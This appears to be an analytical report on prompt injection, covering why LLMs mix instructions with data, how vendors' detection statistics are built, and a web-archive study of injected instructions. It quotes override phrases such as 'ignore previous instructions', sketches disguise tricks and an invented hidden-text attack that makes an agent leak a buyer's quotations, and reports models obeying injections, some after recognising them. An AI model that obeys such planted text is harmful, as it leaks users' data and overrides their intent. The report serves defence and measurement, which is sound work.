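# Prompt Injection in Deployed AI Systems: Measuring How Common It Is and Filtering Long Malicious Inputs

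## What prompt injection is and where it enters a deployed system

Prompt injection is text that someone puts in an AI system's input to make the system follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. It affects applications built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and office assistants, which work by continuing the text they are given. The injected text may come from the user or from a web page, email or file that the system reads. The name dates from 2022. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first among the risks of LLM applications in August 2026, for the third year running.

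Companies that sell protection against these attacks also publish figures for how many they see. Check Point, for example, reported in July 2026 that long malicious inputs were approaching 1% of the prompts it observed. The meaning of such a figure depends on what the product counts as an injection and where along a request's path it scans for one.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. A company that builds an assistant on an LLM writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions about the assistant's job that applies to every request. For each request, the assistant's software joins the system prompt, the user's words and any outside content into a single sequence and passes it to the model. If a user asks for a summary of a contract, the request and the contract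 therefore reach the model in the same form.

In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compared this with an older flaw in web software. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, for example in the name field, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the field's contents so that the database engine never interprets the contents as a command. LLMs have no equivalent because they don't inherently distinguish between instructions and data, and David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a similar fix.

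Current models use role tags to mark where the system prompt, the user's message or the output of a tool begins and ends, and training teaches them to give some roles more authority than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these tags as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) looks for the reason in the internal activations of several models. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the activations. Because the wording was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then put text that reads like a user's request inside a tool tag. If only the tag mattered, the classifier should have returned "tool" almost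 every time, but for three of the models it put the probability of "user" between 79% and 88%. Sounding like the user therefore produces much the same signal inside the model as carrying the user's tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest, and the researchers could measure the confusion before the model produced any tokens.

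It is less clear whether the weakness is permanent. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Rewording prompts and further training did not supply one without making the models less useful. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible if a model maps instructions and data into the same vector space (its internal numerical representation of tokens) and nothing else enforces the separation. The claim does not address how often attacks work, and it does not cover models with a different design. Two such designs exist in research. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens so that they no longer coincide with those of instructions. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports that models receiving the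 system prompt and the user's input through separate streams resist injection better than ordinary models, without any security training. The models tested had 4 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies the attacks by who carries them out. In direct injection, the attacker is the system's main user, and the application appends the user's typed instructions to the more trusted ones from its developer. In indirect injection, a third party who may never use the system alters something it will later read, often harming the main user. If an employee uploads a supplier's file without knowing that it contains an instruction to the model, the injection is still indirect, because a third party wrote the instruction and it reached the model as content.

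Jailbreaking is the attempt to get a model to break its own safety rules, for example by telling it to play a character who never refuses. It needs no third party and works on a model with no application around it. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, wants to keep the two terms separate and has complained that people confuse them (Willison, 2024). Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if it depends on an application that joins trusted and untrusted text.

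A single attack can be both prompt injection and jailbreaking, as when someone types a role-play script into a company's assistant to override its system prompt and obtain forbidden content. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and its definition of direct injection includes user input that triggers unexpected behaviour by accident.

Commercial detectors mostly follow OWASP here. The check on user prompts in Microsoft's detector, Prompt Shields, was formerly called "Jailbreak risk detection". Microsoft lists jailbreak attempts among direct injections on its Azure site, and TrueFoundry, a vendor that builds Prompt Shields into its own product, describes the check as catching both jailbreaks and direct injections. A total from such a product may therefore combine employees' attempts to test a chatbot's limits with outsiders' attempts to plant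 instructions in documents. Prompt Shields classifies attacks in documents separately from attacks in user prompts, so the total could be split, but a published headline figure may not show the split.

### The path of one request

A buyer at a manufacturing firm asks the firm's AI office assistant to summarise a document from a supplier. The document is 8,000 tokens long, perhaps a dozen pages of specifications, prices and delivery terms. A 40-token instruction in the middle, a sentence or two long, tells any AI that processes the file to search the buyer's mailbox for competing quotations and send them to an outside address. The instruction makes up 0.5% of the document and is in white type on a white page, so the buyer sees only a slightly wide gap between two paragraphs.

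Prompt injection can enter a deployed system through ordinary office work. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* reports a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, in which 82% said that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. Summarising documents and answering email are among the usual tasks. The same article describes GeminiJack, in which instructions in shared documents and calendar entries made Google's enterprise search assistant leak data. David C illustrates prompt injection with a CV whose hidden text tells a recruiter's screening tool to approve the candidate. Injections on the web are often hidden too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found about 70% of its confirmed injections in parts of a page that a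 browser never displays.

When the buyer presses enter, the assistant's software starts with the system prompt and adds the buyer's request, which may be only fifteen words long. It then adds the text extracted from the supplier's file. Plain-text extraction drops colour, so the white sentence now looks like every other sentence. Many assistants also search the company's own records for related material, such as last year's contract, and add the passages they find, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives all of this as one sequence.

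A simple chatbot would now return a summary and stop. An agent, a system in which a language model calls tools and acts on their results, may continue. The model writes a request to search the mailbox, and the software runs the search and adds the result (the tool output) to the sequence for another round. NIST says injection is more dangerous in agents because this loop lets text in the input lead to actions. In the buyer's case, the instruction enters with the file and causes harm two rounds later, when the model calls the mail tool to send a message. The mailbox search also brings in more text from outsiders, any of which could contain another injection.

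A security product can examine text at several places on this path, and no two of them offer the same view.

| Where the product sits | Text within its view | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | What the buyer types, pastes or uploads | The system prompt, retrieved documents and tool outputs, which the assistant's servers add later |
| Network gateway | Requests and replies that cross the company's boundary, if the gateway can decrypt them | Anything the assistant fetches inside its vendor's own data centre |
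| Application interface | The assembled input before each model call, and the output after it | Traffic from applications whose developers never installed the check |
| Model provider | The whole sequence that the model receives | Which parts came from outsiders, unless the application labels them; what happened after a tool call |

Vendors offer checks at more than one of these points. Writer, which sells an assistant platform to companies, documents checks that run before the model call and others that run on the output. Microsoft's Prompt Shields content filter can look for instructions in the documents accompanying a request. Where a check runs also changes what counts as one input. A browser product may record the buyer's request as one short prompt with an attachment, while a check at the application interface receives a single input of more than 8,000 tokens. If the task takes three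 rounds, that check may receive the same supplier document three times.

### What a detector counts

A detector is a classifier or model that scores an input for injection. Its operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more injections and raises more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 documents pass through a detector in a month and that 100 of them carry an injection:

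| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an injection | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of inputs that contain an injection, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of injected inputs that the detector flags, 90 in 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, 99 in 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that contain an injection, 90 in 189, or 48%. The detection rate is the share of all inputs that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly, 189 in 10,000, or 1.9%.

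In live traffic, the operator sees only the bottom row. To fill in the two rows above it, people have to read the documents, including a sample of those the detector let through.

A payload is the whole input that a detector flags as carrying an injection, but writers also use the word for the malicious instruction alone. The supplier's document is an 8,000-token payload in the first sense and contains a 40-token payload in the second, so a report of "long payloads" may describe long attacks or short attacks in long files.

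### Presence, detection and success

The injected instruction is present in the supplier's document whether or not any product detects it, and detection may be less likely if the document is long. A detector can also report an injection where none exists, such as when a security handbook quotes an attack to explain it.

Whether an injection succeeds depends on what the assistant does, but researchers define success differently. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) counts an attack as successful when the model responds to the injected instruction instead of treating it as part of the data. For an agent, success can instead require that the action be completed. If the model writes a request to send the buyer's quotations and the mail system refuses it, the attack succeeds under the first definition but does the firm no harm. In their test of web-browsing agents,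 Ye and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. An attack success rate (ASR), the share of injection attempts after which the model does what the attacker wanted, is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the researchers used.

The web study by Khodayari and colleagues measures the three events separately. A search for known attack phrases produced 31,206 matches. The researchers confirmed 15,387 of them, just under half, as injections; the others came from harmless settings such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. In 5,200 controlled trials on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. Counting every match as an attack would therefore double the number of confirmed injections and overstate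 the number likely to work by far more. The search can also undercount, because it misses injections that don't use a listed phrase.

Public incident records include only successful attacks that someone noticed and disclosed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten if it were ranked by recorded incidents. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the record would also be short if most injections failed, or if firms like the buyer's never found out where their quotations went.

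## How security products count malicious prompts

Security vendors have a larger source of evidence than public incident records. Their products inspect customers' AI traffic every day and keep records, called telemetry, of both failed and successful attacks. To turn telemetry into a percentage, a vendor captures traffic, classifies it, applies a threshold, combines the results from many customers and decides what to publish. The vendor's choices at these steps can change the percentage severalfold even if attackers' behaviour stays the same.

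### From one document to a percentage

In the buyer's case, a detector at the application interface may receive the supplier's document in all three rounds of the task and record three malicious prompts. A browser product at the same firm records one short, harmless prompt with an attachment. Both records are accurate, but they lead to different detection rates.

Vendors also capture only part of their customers' traffic. Netskope, which sells a platform that inspects companies' web and cloud traffic, based its AI Report: 2026 on data from a subset of its customers between June 2025 and July 2026. Its figures for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, cover servers on the internet but not those on an employee's machine or inside the company network. Check Point sells a firewall that blocks injections at the edge of a customer's network,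 a product that supervises agents, and another that checks employees' prompts for sensitive data. A rate measured by one of these products would be weak evidence about the traffic that passes through the others.

At the classification step, Netskope puts prompt injection and jailbreaking in a single category. It covers any attempt by a user or agent to bypass guardrails, subvert system instructions or force an AI system into a restricted action. Netskope says many of these cases are indirect injections but gives no figure.

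The threshold then determines which cases count. If a large share of traffic scores just above it, an engineer who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms will also lower the published rate. Netskope's report does not state the threshold behind its figures.

Combining customers' results is hard because some customers send far more prompts than others. Netskope reports that the typical organisation sends 4,731 prompts a week, while the top quarter send at least 19,292 and the top 1% send hundreds of thousands. The table below uses invented numbers for five companies, one of which runs agents on a large scale.

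| Company | Prompts in a month | Flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| B | 2,000 | 18 | 0.9% |
| C | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% |
| D | 5,000 | 100 | 2.0% |
| E | 990,000 | 990 | 0.1% |
| All five together | 1,000,000 | 1,130 | 0.11% |

From the same data, a vendor could report a detection rate of 0.11% by pooling all the prompts, or 0.9%, about eight times as much, by taking the median of the five companies' rates. The pooled rate mostly describes Company E, while the median describes a typical customer, without weighting customers by traffic.

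Finally, the vendor chooses which months, categories and comparisons to publish. Check Point, Netskope and most of the companies that repeat their kind of figures sell protection against the threats being counted, so they have an interest in alarming numbers. This gives readers a reason to want the method published with the numbers, though it isn't evidence that the numbers are wrong.

### Check Point's figures for January to May 2026

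The fivefold rise comes from Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, released on 14 July 2026. A chart in the chapter on attacks against AI systems shows the median detection rate for each month from January to May, separately for short and long payloads, on a scale that ends at 1%. According to the text, the rate for short payloads remained broadly stable, while detections of larger payloads increased roughly fivefold between March and May, approaching 1% "of everything observed" in May. If the fivefold increase applies to the rate, the March rate for larger payloads was just under 0.2%.

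Check Point Research takes this as a sign of indirect injection. It argues that as companies adopted agents, prompts grew to include web pages, documents and the output of other tools, where attackers hide indirect injections. Long payloads are therefore more typical of attacks that arrive in content. The report calls the pattern consistent with indirect injection becoming an operational threat. Its online summary is a little more cautious and says the pattern suggests that indirect injection is becoming "more operationally relevant", while the Check Point blog post refers to a routine attack path.

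This argument works only if "payload" means the whole prompt. If Check Point measured the instruction alone, the supplier's file would belong on the stable line. Even if the payload is the whole prompt, its length is only indirect evidence of where an attack came from, because an employee who pastes a three-page role-play script into a chatbot also produces a long payload, and that is direct injection. A count of long detections that separated user messages from retrieved documents and tool outputs would test the inference properly, but the chapter does not include one.

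The chapter also gives no minimum length for a long payload. The supplier's 8,000-token document would probably qualify under any sensible definition. But with a cut-off of a few hundred tokens, the long group would also include many prompts that people typed or pasted themselves, and the link between length and indirect injection would be weaker.

#### One per cent of what?

The text and the chart point to different denominators. The summary's phrase is "observed prompts", which suggests that Check Point divided the long detections by all prompts of any length. The chart's caption describes a detection rate by payload size, which suggests that it divided the long detections by the long prompts only. Suppose that Check Point observed a million prompts in May and that 100,000 of them were long:

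| Meaning of the 1% | Long prompts flagged | Share of all prompts | Share of long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all prompts | 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Share of long prompts | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

If the figure is a share of all prompts, the detector flagged one long prompt in ten, which would be an extraordinary amount of hostile or misclassified material for ordinary business traffic. If it is a share of long prompts, the detector flagged one in a hundred of them, and long malicious prompts made up only a thousandth of all prompts. The two readings converge as long prompts make up more of the traffic.

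The denominator also affects the trend. If companies send more long prompts and the detector flags the same proportion of them, flagged prompts rise as a share of all prompts but not as a share of long prompts.

The chart more likely shows a share of long prompts, because a line for each payload size usually has its own denominator. "Everything observed" may be a loose description of that denominator. But the chapter does not make this clear, and anyone who quotes the figure as "1% of all prompts" is relying on the less likely meaning.

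#### The median, the sample and the errors

The rate is labeled a median in the chart's title, but the title doesn't specify what it is the median of. If Check Point calculated a rate for each customer and took the middle one, about half of its customers had a higher rate in May. Like the 0.9% for the five invented companies, that median would not be a share of everything the vendor observed. If Check Point calculated a rate for each day of the month, the median would describe a typical day across all customers.

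A single large customer that tested its defences with thousands of attacks in May could multiply a pooled rate but would barely move a median across customers. If Check Point's figure is such a median, the increase affected a broad group of customers.

The chapter also does not give the sample size. If a typical customer sent 500 long prompts a month, an increase from 0.2% to 1% would mean five flagged prompts instead of one. With 500,000 long prompts, it would mean 5,000 instead of 1,000, which chance could hardly explain.

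The chapter also gives no error rates for the detector. A false-positive rate of 1% on long prompts would produce the May figure even if there were no attacks.

The same report also gives a percentage for high-risk prompts, which readers could easily confuse with the previous figure. These are prompts in which employees risk exposing sensitive data, such as credentials or source code, and most of them involve no attacker. Their share rose from 2% to 4% over the past year and reached 5.91% in business services.

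Researchers at Lakera AI, whose head of research is also head of research for agent security at Check Point, examined attacks on customers over 30 days in the last quarter of 2025. They found that indirect attacks succeeded with fewer attempts than direct ones, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026*. This finding doesn't measure how often attacks arrive, so it can't be used to extend the chart backwards.

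### Netskope's share of alerts

Netskope's figure has a different denominator again. The company ranks AI risks by how often each one appears among its alerts, the warnings its platform raises when traffic breaks a customer's policy. Express Computer gives the breakdown:

| Type of violation | Alerts per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Sensitive data sent to an AI service (upstream) | 8,752 |
| Restricted data returned by an AI service (downstream) | 924 |
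| Inappropriate content | 154 |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaking | 129 |
| Deliberate requests for sensitive data | 28 |
| Malicious code | 5 |

These add up to 9,992. The other eight alerts are presumably for piracy and copyright, a seventh type in Netskope's own list.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking therefore make up 1.29% of alerts. This share and Check Point's figure of almost 1% do not support each other, despite being close, because most prompts never cause an alert. The share also depends on violations unrelated to injection. If customers tightened their rules on confidential data and upstream alerts doubled, total alerts would rise to 18,752 and the share made up by the 129 injection alerts would fall to 0.69%, even though the number of attacks had not fallen.

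Netskope also publishes weekly figures per organisation, so it is tempting to convert the share of alerts into a share of prompts. The report gives 69 upstream violations a week. If those are 87.52% of all alerts, the organisation has about 79 alerts a week:

69 ÷ 0.8752 ≈ 79

Of those, 1.29%, or about one a week, would be injection or jailbreak attempts. That is roughly 0.02% of all 4,731 weekly prompts.

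The same calculation should also work from the downstream violations, which the report lists as 31 a week. If those are 9.24% of all alerts, the organisation has about 335 alerts a week, and 4.3 of them are injection or jailbreak attempts. That is 0.09% of prompts, or one in 1,100, which is more than four times the first estimate.

The conversion fails because the two sets of figures describe different populations. The weekly figures show 45 downstream violations for every 100 upstream ones, while the breakdown of alerts shows 11. Netskope calls the weekly figures averages in its text, but its chart captions describe medians with quartiles. The median numbers of upstream and downstream violations may come from different organisations, and neither has to match a breakdown that pools alerts from all organisations.

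A few organisations with enormous numbers of upstream alerts could skew the pooled breakdown enough to produce the gap. A difference between how Netskope counts violations and how it counts alerts could also produce it, but the report does not describe one. Timing does not explain the gap, because the weekly figures a year earlier were 12 downstream and 44 upstream, which is still 27 downstream for every 100 upstream. Larger customers generally don't explain it either, since the top quarter reports 206 downstream violations a week against 300 to 400 upstream.

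The alerts also may not correspond one to one with the 4,731 prompts. Netskope lists injection and jailbreaking as a risk in both prompts and responses, so some alerts may come from an AI system's responses, and one prompt could cause several alerts. The true share could therefore lie outside the range from 0.02% to 0.09%, and the estimate does not show that Netskope's customers face fewer injections than Check Point's.

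Netskope's report shows no trend for prompt injection. The company says that adversarial risks, including prompt injection, are rising, but the report's charts over time cover data violations, AI use, and malicious links and lures.

### Prompts, sessions, alerts and organisations

Counting each malicious prompt suits a company that wants to know how much traffic its filter will stop. It is less suitable for counting attacks, because an agent can read one malicious document many times, and each reading may add to the count. A per-prompt count can also miss multi-turn attacks, which Check Point Research lists among common techniques. The attacker builds up the attack over several messages so that no single prompt triggers a refusal, and a detector that scores each message separately may flag none of them.

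Counting by session would make the buyer's whole task one case and a multi-turn attack another, which is closer to what most people mean by an attack. But the product has to group related messages, and the vendor has to decide when a session ends. Depending on that decision, an agent that works through a mailbox all night could produce one session or several hundred. Neither Check Point's chart nor Netskope's breakdown uses sessions.

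Alerts help the security staff who have to investigate them, but they are harder for anyone outside the firm to interpret because they depend on both attackers' behaviour and the customer's policies.

ITPro's *CrowdStrike says AI is officially supercharging cyber attacks* reports that CrowdStrike, another security vendor, found criminals injecting malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations. They used the prompts to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. This count measures how widely the problem has spread, and it is more serious than a count of suspicious prompts because it covers organisations where attackers acted. It does not show what share of prompts was malicious.

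Turning such a count into a percentage of organisations creates another problem, because the percentage depends heavily on how much traffic each one sends. Suppose a detector flags one prompt in 1,000, independently of the others. The probability that an organisation with 4,731 prompts a week sees at least one flag is:

1 − 0.999^4,731 ≈ 0.99

A vendor could then announce that 99% of organisations encountered malicious prompts in a single week, even if 99.9% of the prompts in the same data raised no suspicion.

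Some published figures count vulnerabilities rather than traffic. Expert Insights' *HackerOne* describes a 540% increase in prompt injection vulnerabilities on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws to companies. Researchers found these weaknesses, usually with the company's permission. The article also says that organisations' adoption of AI programmes grew by 270%. If both percentages are increases over the same year, there were 6.4 times as many vulnerabilities in 3.7 times as many programmes, so the number of vulnerabilities per programme rose by about 73%.

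Model providers and large cloud platforms could publish a much broader rate, since they handle requests from many thousands of customers who use different security products or none. They don't appear to publish the share of their own traffic that they flag for prompt injection, though they do release related information. For example, Check Point Research cites a Microsoft investigation that found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of instructions hidden in "Summarize with AI" links that told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. No total is given for comparison, so a rate can't be calculated from this count.

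Providers also publish their own test results. Polygraf AI's *Prompt Injection Attacks* reproduces figures from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic tested as an agent operating a graphical interface. Without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% when the attacker had 200 attempts. These results show what may happen once an attack arrives. To estimate the number of successful attacks, a customer also needs to know how many attacks arrive, and the public evidence on that comes mainly from security vendors.

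### The "340% increase"

Many articles say that prompt injection attacks rose by 340% in a year. Logan Kelly of Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, gives the most detailed attribution. He attributes the number to a report by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit that publishes security standards. According to Kelly, the report draws on "industry threat intelligence" from the last quarter of 2025 and documents an increase of about 340% in recorded attempts.

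The Center for Internet Security's own announcements do not support the 340% figure. Its press release of 1 April, *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), calls the threat serious and growing but gives no growth rate. The summary page for the white paper, *Prompt Injections* (2026), says only that injections are "likely an increasing threat" to state and local government. Help Net Security's account of the paper does not mention the figure either.

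Kelly also attributes to the same paper the claims that two-thirds of successful attacks went undetected for over 72 hours and that more than 80% of documented attempts were indirect. These two figures are also missing from the press release, the summary page and the news article. All three figures may appear in the full white paper, but as Kelly describes it, the 340% comes from someone else's data, and he does not say whose.

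Other writers attribute the number to OWASP. AI Magicx's *Prompt Injection Attacks* credits "OWASP's 2026 LLM Security Report" but provides no link. UD (2026), in a 12 May article for business leaders in Hong Kong, credits "OWASP's 2026 data". According to SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds*, OWASP published its 2026 list of LLM risks on 4 August, so the list cannot be UD's source. Another OWASP document could contain the number, but neither attribution is specific enough to check.

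UD's article also says, alongside the 340% figure, that only 34.7% of organisations have dedicated defences. Kelly uses the same percentage and traces it to a VentureBeat survey of 100 technical decision-makers, published in December 2025. UD's opening paragraph therefore appears to combine numbers from unrelated sources, which makes its attribution to OWASP less convincing. It also describes the 340% as a surge "in 2026", when little more than four months of the year had passed.

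Several companies present the 340% increase as their own finding. ThreatCluster's *OrcaRouter AI Threat Report 2026 Highlights Rising Prompt Injection Risks* attributes it to research by OrcaRouter. Astra Bastion's *State of AI Security 2026* lists it among the results of an analysis of more than 10,000 security incidents. AgentGate describes research on over 500 deployed AI systems and reports the same increase, but only for indirect injection. Polygraf AI repeats Kelly's description almost exactly, citing threat intelligence from the last quarter of 2025 without naming a source.

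Publications probably copied the 340% figure from one another and lost its source along the way, because separate studies of incidents, deployments and attempts would be very unlikely to all produce the same number. The figure can be traced only as far as the unnamed threat intelligence that Kelly describes, so there is no reason to treat the repetitions as independent confirmation.

The percentage also means little without the counts behind it, which Kelly, AI Magicx and Polygraf AI don't give. An increase of 340% means 4.4 times as many attempts, which could be a change from 5 to 22 or from 5,000 to 22,000.

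## How injected instructions are counted on the public web

Security vendors calculate their figures from private traffic, so outsiders cannot repeat their counts. Counts of injections on public web pages are easier to check. Common Crawl, a public archive, publishes copies of billions of pages every month, and anyone with enough computing power can search them. Such a search measures how many pages carry an injection, but not how often AI systems read one.

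### Searching an archive for known phrases

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. A host is the server named in a web address, and it may hold one page or millions. Running a detection model over all this text would have cost too much, so they searched for phrases instead.

The researchers collected typical wordings, such as "ignore previous instructions", from research papers, industry reports and published attack demonstrations. They then identified the patterns in these wordings and substituted other words, such as "commands" for "instructions". After removing duplicates, they had 3,963 phrases, which they call indicators.

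The Aho–Corasick algorithm finds all 3,963 phrases in a single pass through the archive, instead of one pass for each phrase. It arranges the phrases in a tree, where phrases with the same beginning share a branch, as "ignore all previous instructions" and "ignore all prior instructions" do up to "ignore all pr". The program reads a page one character at a time and moves along the tree while the text matches. When the next character fits no branch, the program jumps to the point in the tree for the longest ending of the text just read that could also begin a phrase, and continues without rereading anything. The running time therefore depends on the length of the page and hardly at all on the number of phrases.

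The search produced 27,860 matches on 20,350 pages.

### Separating injections from writing about them

A tutorial on prompt injection contains the same phrases as an attack, so the researchers had to check the matches. They took 1,000 characters of context for each one, noted where on the page it appeared, and grouped matches with the same phrase, context and position. They read a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn the common harmless types, such as code examples, and gave the same label to other matches in the same surroundings. For the rest, they opened representative pages in a browser, then read any unresolved matches one by one. They counted a match as an injection if it worked as an instruction to a machine and did not merely quote or explain one.

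They confirmed 12,075 instances, or 43% of the matches, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. This gives two rates:

9,676 pages ÷ 1,200 million URLs ≈ 8 per million

285 hosts ÷ 24.8 million hosts ≈ 11 per million

The 43% figure overstates how accurate phrase matching is on ordinary page text. The researchers accepted every match in an HTTP header, one of the lines a server sends before the page, because such phrases are very unlikely to appear there by accident. Headers accounted for 5,408 of the confirmed instances. Of the other 22,452 matches, the researchers confirmed 6,667, or 30%. Google had the same difficulty in its own search of Common Crawl, published in April 2026. Most of the matching text came from harmless material, such as research papers and security articles about prompt injection.

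The study's larger total of 15,387 includes 3,312 instances from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find servers by scanning internet addresses. The researchers asked these services only for results that matched a phrase, so they have no count of clean pages from these services. Dividing the larger total by 1.2 billion therefore wouldn't give a valid rate.

### Why the count is a lower bound

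A search for the 3,963 phrases might miss the instruction in the supplier's document if it appeared on a web page. The search also misses most injections in other languages and all those inside images.

Attackers can also disguise the listed phrases. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes pages whose authors put invisible characters between letters, replaced Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, or encoded the instruction so that a script decodes it only after the page loads. A model may still be able to read the disguised text, but an exact phrase search misses it.

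Common Crawl's archive misses some injections. It leaves out pages behind a login and most social media. A site can also recognise AI agents and show the injection only to them, so the archived copy doesn't contain it.

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the confirmed injections were attempts to override the model's current task. But they built their phrase list partly from override commands, so the search was likely to return many of them. The figure covers only injections that this search can find, and subtler ones may be common.

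### Page counts and host counts

The researchers also recorded who had put each of the 12,075 instructions on the page:

| Source of the instruction | Instances | Pages | Hosts | Pages per host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 | 42 |
| Third parties whose listings the site carries, such as job adverts | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 | 82 |
| Users, in comments and forum posts | 220 | 127 | 81 | 1.6 |

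An operator can add the same header to every page of a site by changing one server setting. The 42 pages per host in the top row may therefore reflect one decision per host, so the number of hosts is a better guide to how many operators use injections. On a job board, each advert may come from a different employer, so the number of pages is the better guide. The page count is always the right one for estimating how likely a randomly chosen page is to carry an injection.

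Page and host counts can differ widely, even for similar instructions. In the combined data, a request to tell a story about some topic appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, while a request to return a fixed piece of text indefinitely appears on 1,019 pages and 1,018 hosts. The host count for the second request may still overstate the number of people involved. Nearly the same number of hosts, 1,017, send a header called X-LLM, so a single operator or shared software could account for most of them.

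### What the instructions ask for

Most injected instructions follow a small number of templates. Grouping the 15,387 instances by wording produced 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of the instances. The most common template, a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, accounts for 3,504 instances on 373 hosts.

The researchers also grouped the instructions by purpose. The shares below add up to more than 100% because one instruction can have several purposes.

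| Purpose | Typical request | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | Print one word millions of times | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect content or personal data | Do not train on this page | 4,093 | 27% |
| Identify bots | Begin the job application with a given phrase | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override with no clear purpose | Ignore all instructions and do something else | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, page or person | Give only a positive review | 1,521 | 10% |
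| Steal data | Send any API keys to this address | 13 | 0.1% |

Many of these authors are defending their own sites. A publisher who doesn't want a model trained on its articles, or an employer who wants to spot applications written by a bot, may use the same wording as an attacker. The study classes disruption as offensive, but the motive can also be defensive. One example pairs a request for random numbers with a warning to companies that train models on the site's content, so the author apparently wants to spoil the scraped data. Only the 13 attempts to steal data closely resemble the instruction in the supplier's document.

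Headers hold 7,887 instances, slightly more than half of the total, and make up most of the 70% that a browser never displays. Authors who put the text in the displayed part of the page usually hid it with styling, most often by matching the text colour to the background, as in the supplier's file. Only 236 instances were visible to a visitor. Because hidden instructions are so common on the web, removing hidden text before a model reads the page is an obvious defence.

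Unit 42 reports a very different pattern, with visible plain text the most common delivery method at 37.8%. Headers, which its list of delivery methods doesn't mention, may explain part of the gap, but they can't explain all of it. Among the instructions in the displayed part of the page that Khodayari and colleagues could still find and test, only 8% were visible. The two teams collected different sets of pages, and neither percentage should be applied to web injections in general.

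### How often models follow the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues randomly sampled 100 different instructions, each with a page on which it appeared. They asked the 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials, and read all the answers.

| Format | What the model receives | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, without any markup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
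| Snapshot | A structured description of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The source code and the headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

According to the researchers, markup shows the model where an instruction comes from. A sentence inside an HTML comment or invisible box looks suspicious, but in plain text the same sentence looks like part of the article.

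Errors complicate this reading, because some of the HTML and raw responses were too long for the context window, the most text a model can read at once. A trial that failed this way doesn't show that the model resisted the injection. Counting only the trials without errors raises the compliance rate from 1.1% to 1.4% for HTML and from 0.2% to 0.3% for raw responses, both still well below the rate for plain text. The comparison remains imperfect, because the small models failed most often and were also the most likely to obey. The snapshot format gives the fairest test because it keeps the structure and caused few errors, and its compliance rate was still less than a third of the plain-text rate.

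The plain-text rate may be too low. Converting a page to plain text normally removes headers and comments, along with any instructions inside them. If the sample included pages with injections in those places, some of the plain-text trials contained no injection for the model to follow.

The peak rate of 8% (24 of 300 plain-text trials) comes from the three smallest models, which have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Across all formats, the two closed-source models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, followed the instruction in 5 of 800 trials and pointed out the injection in about a quarter of the 800. In six trials, a model identified the injected instruction and obeyed it anyway.

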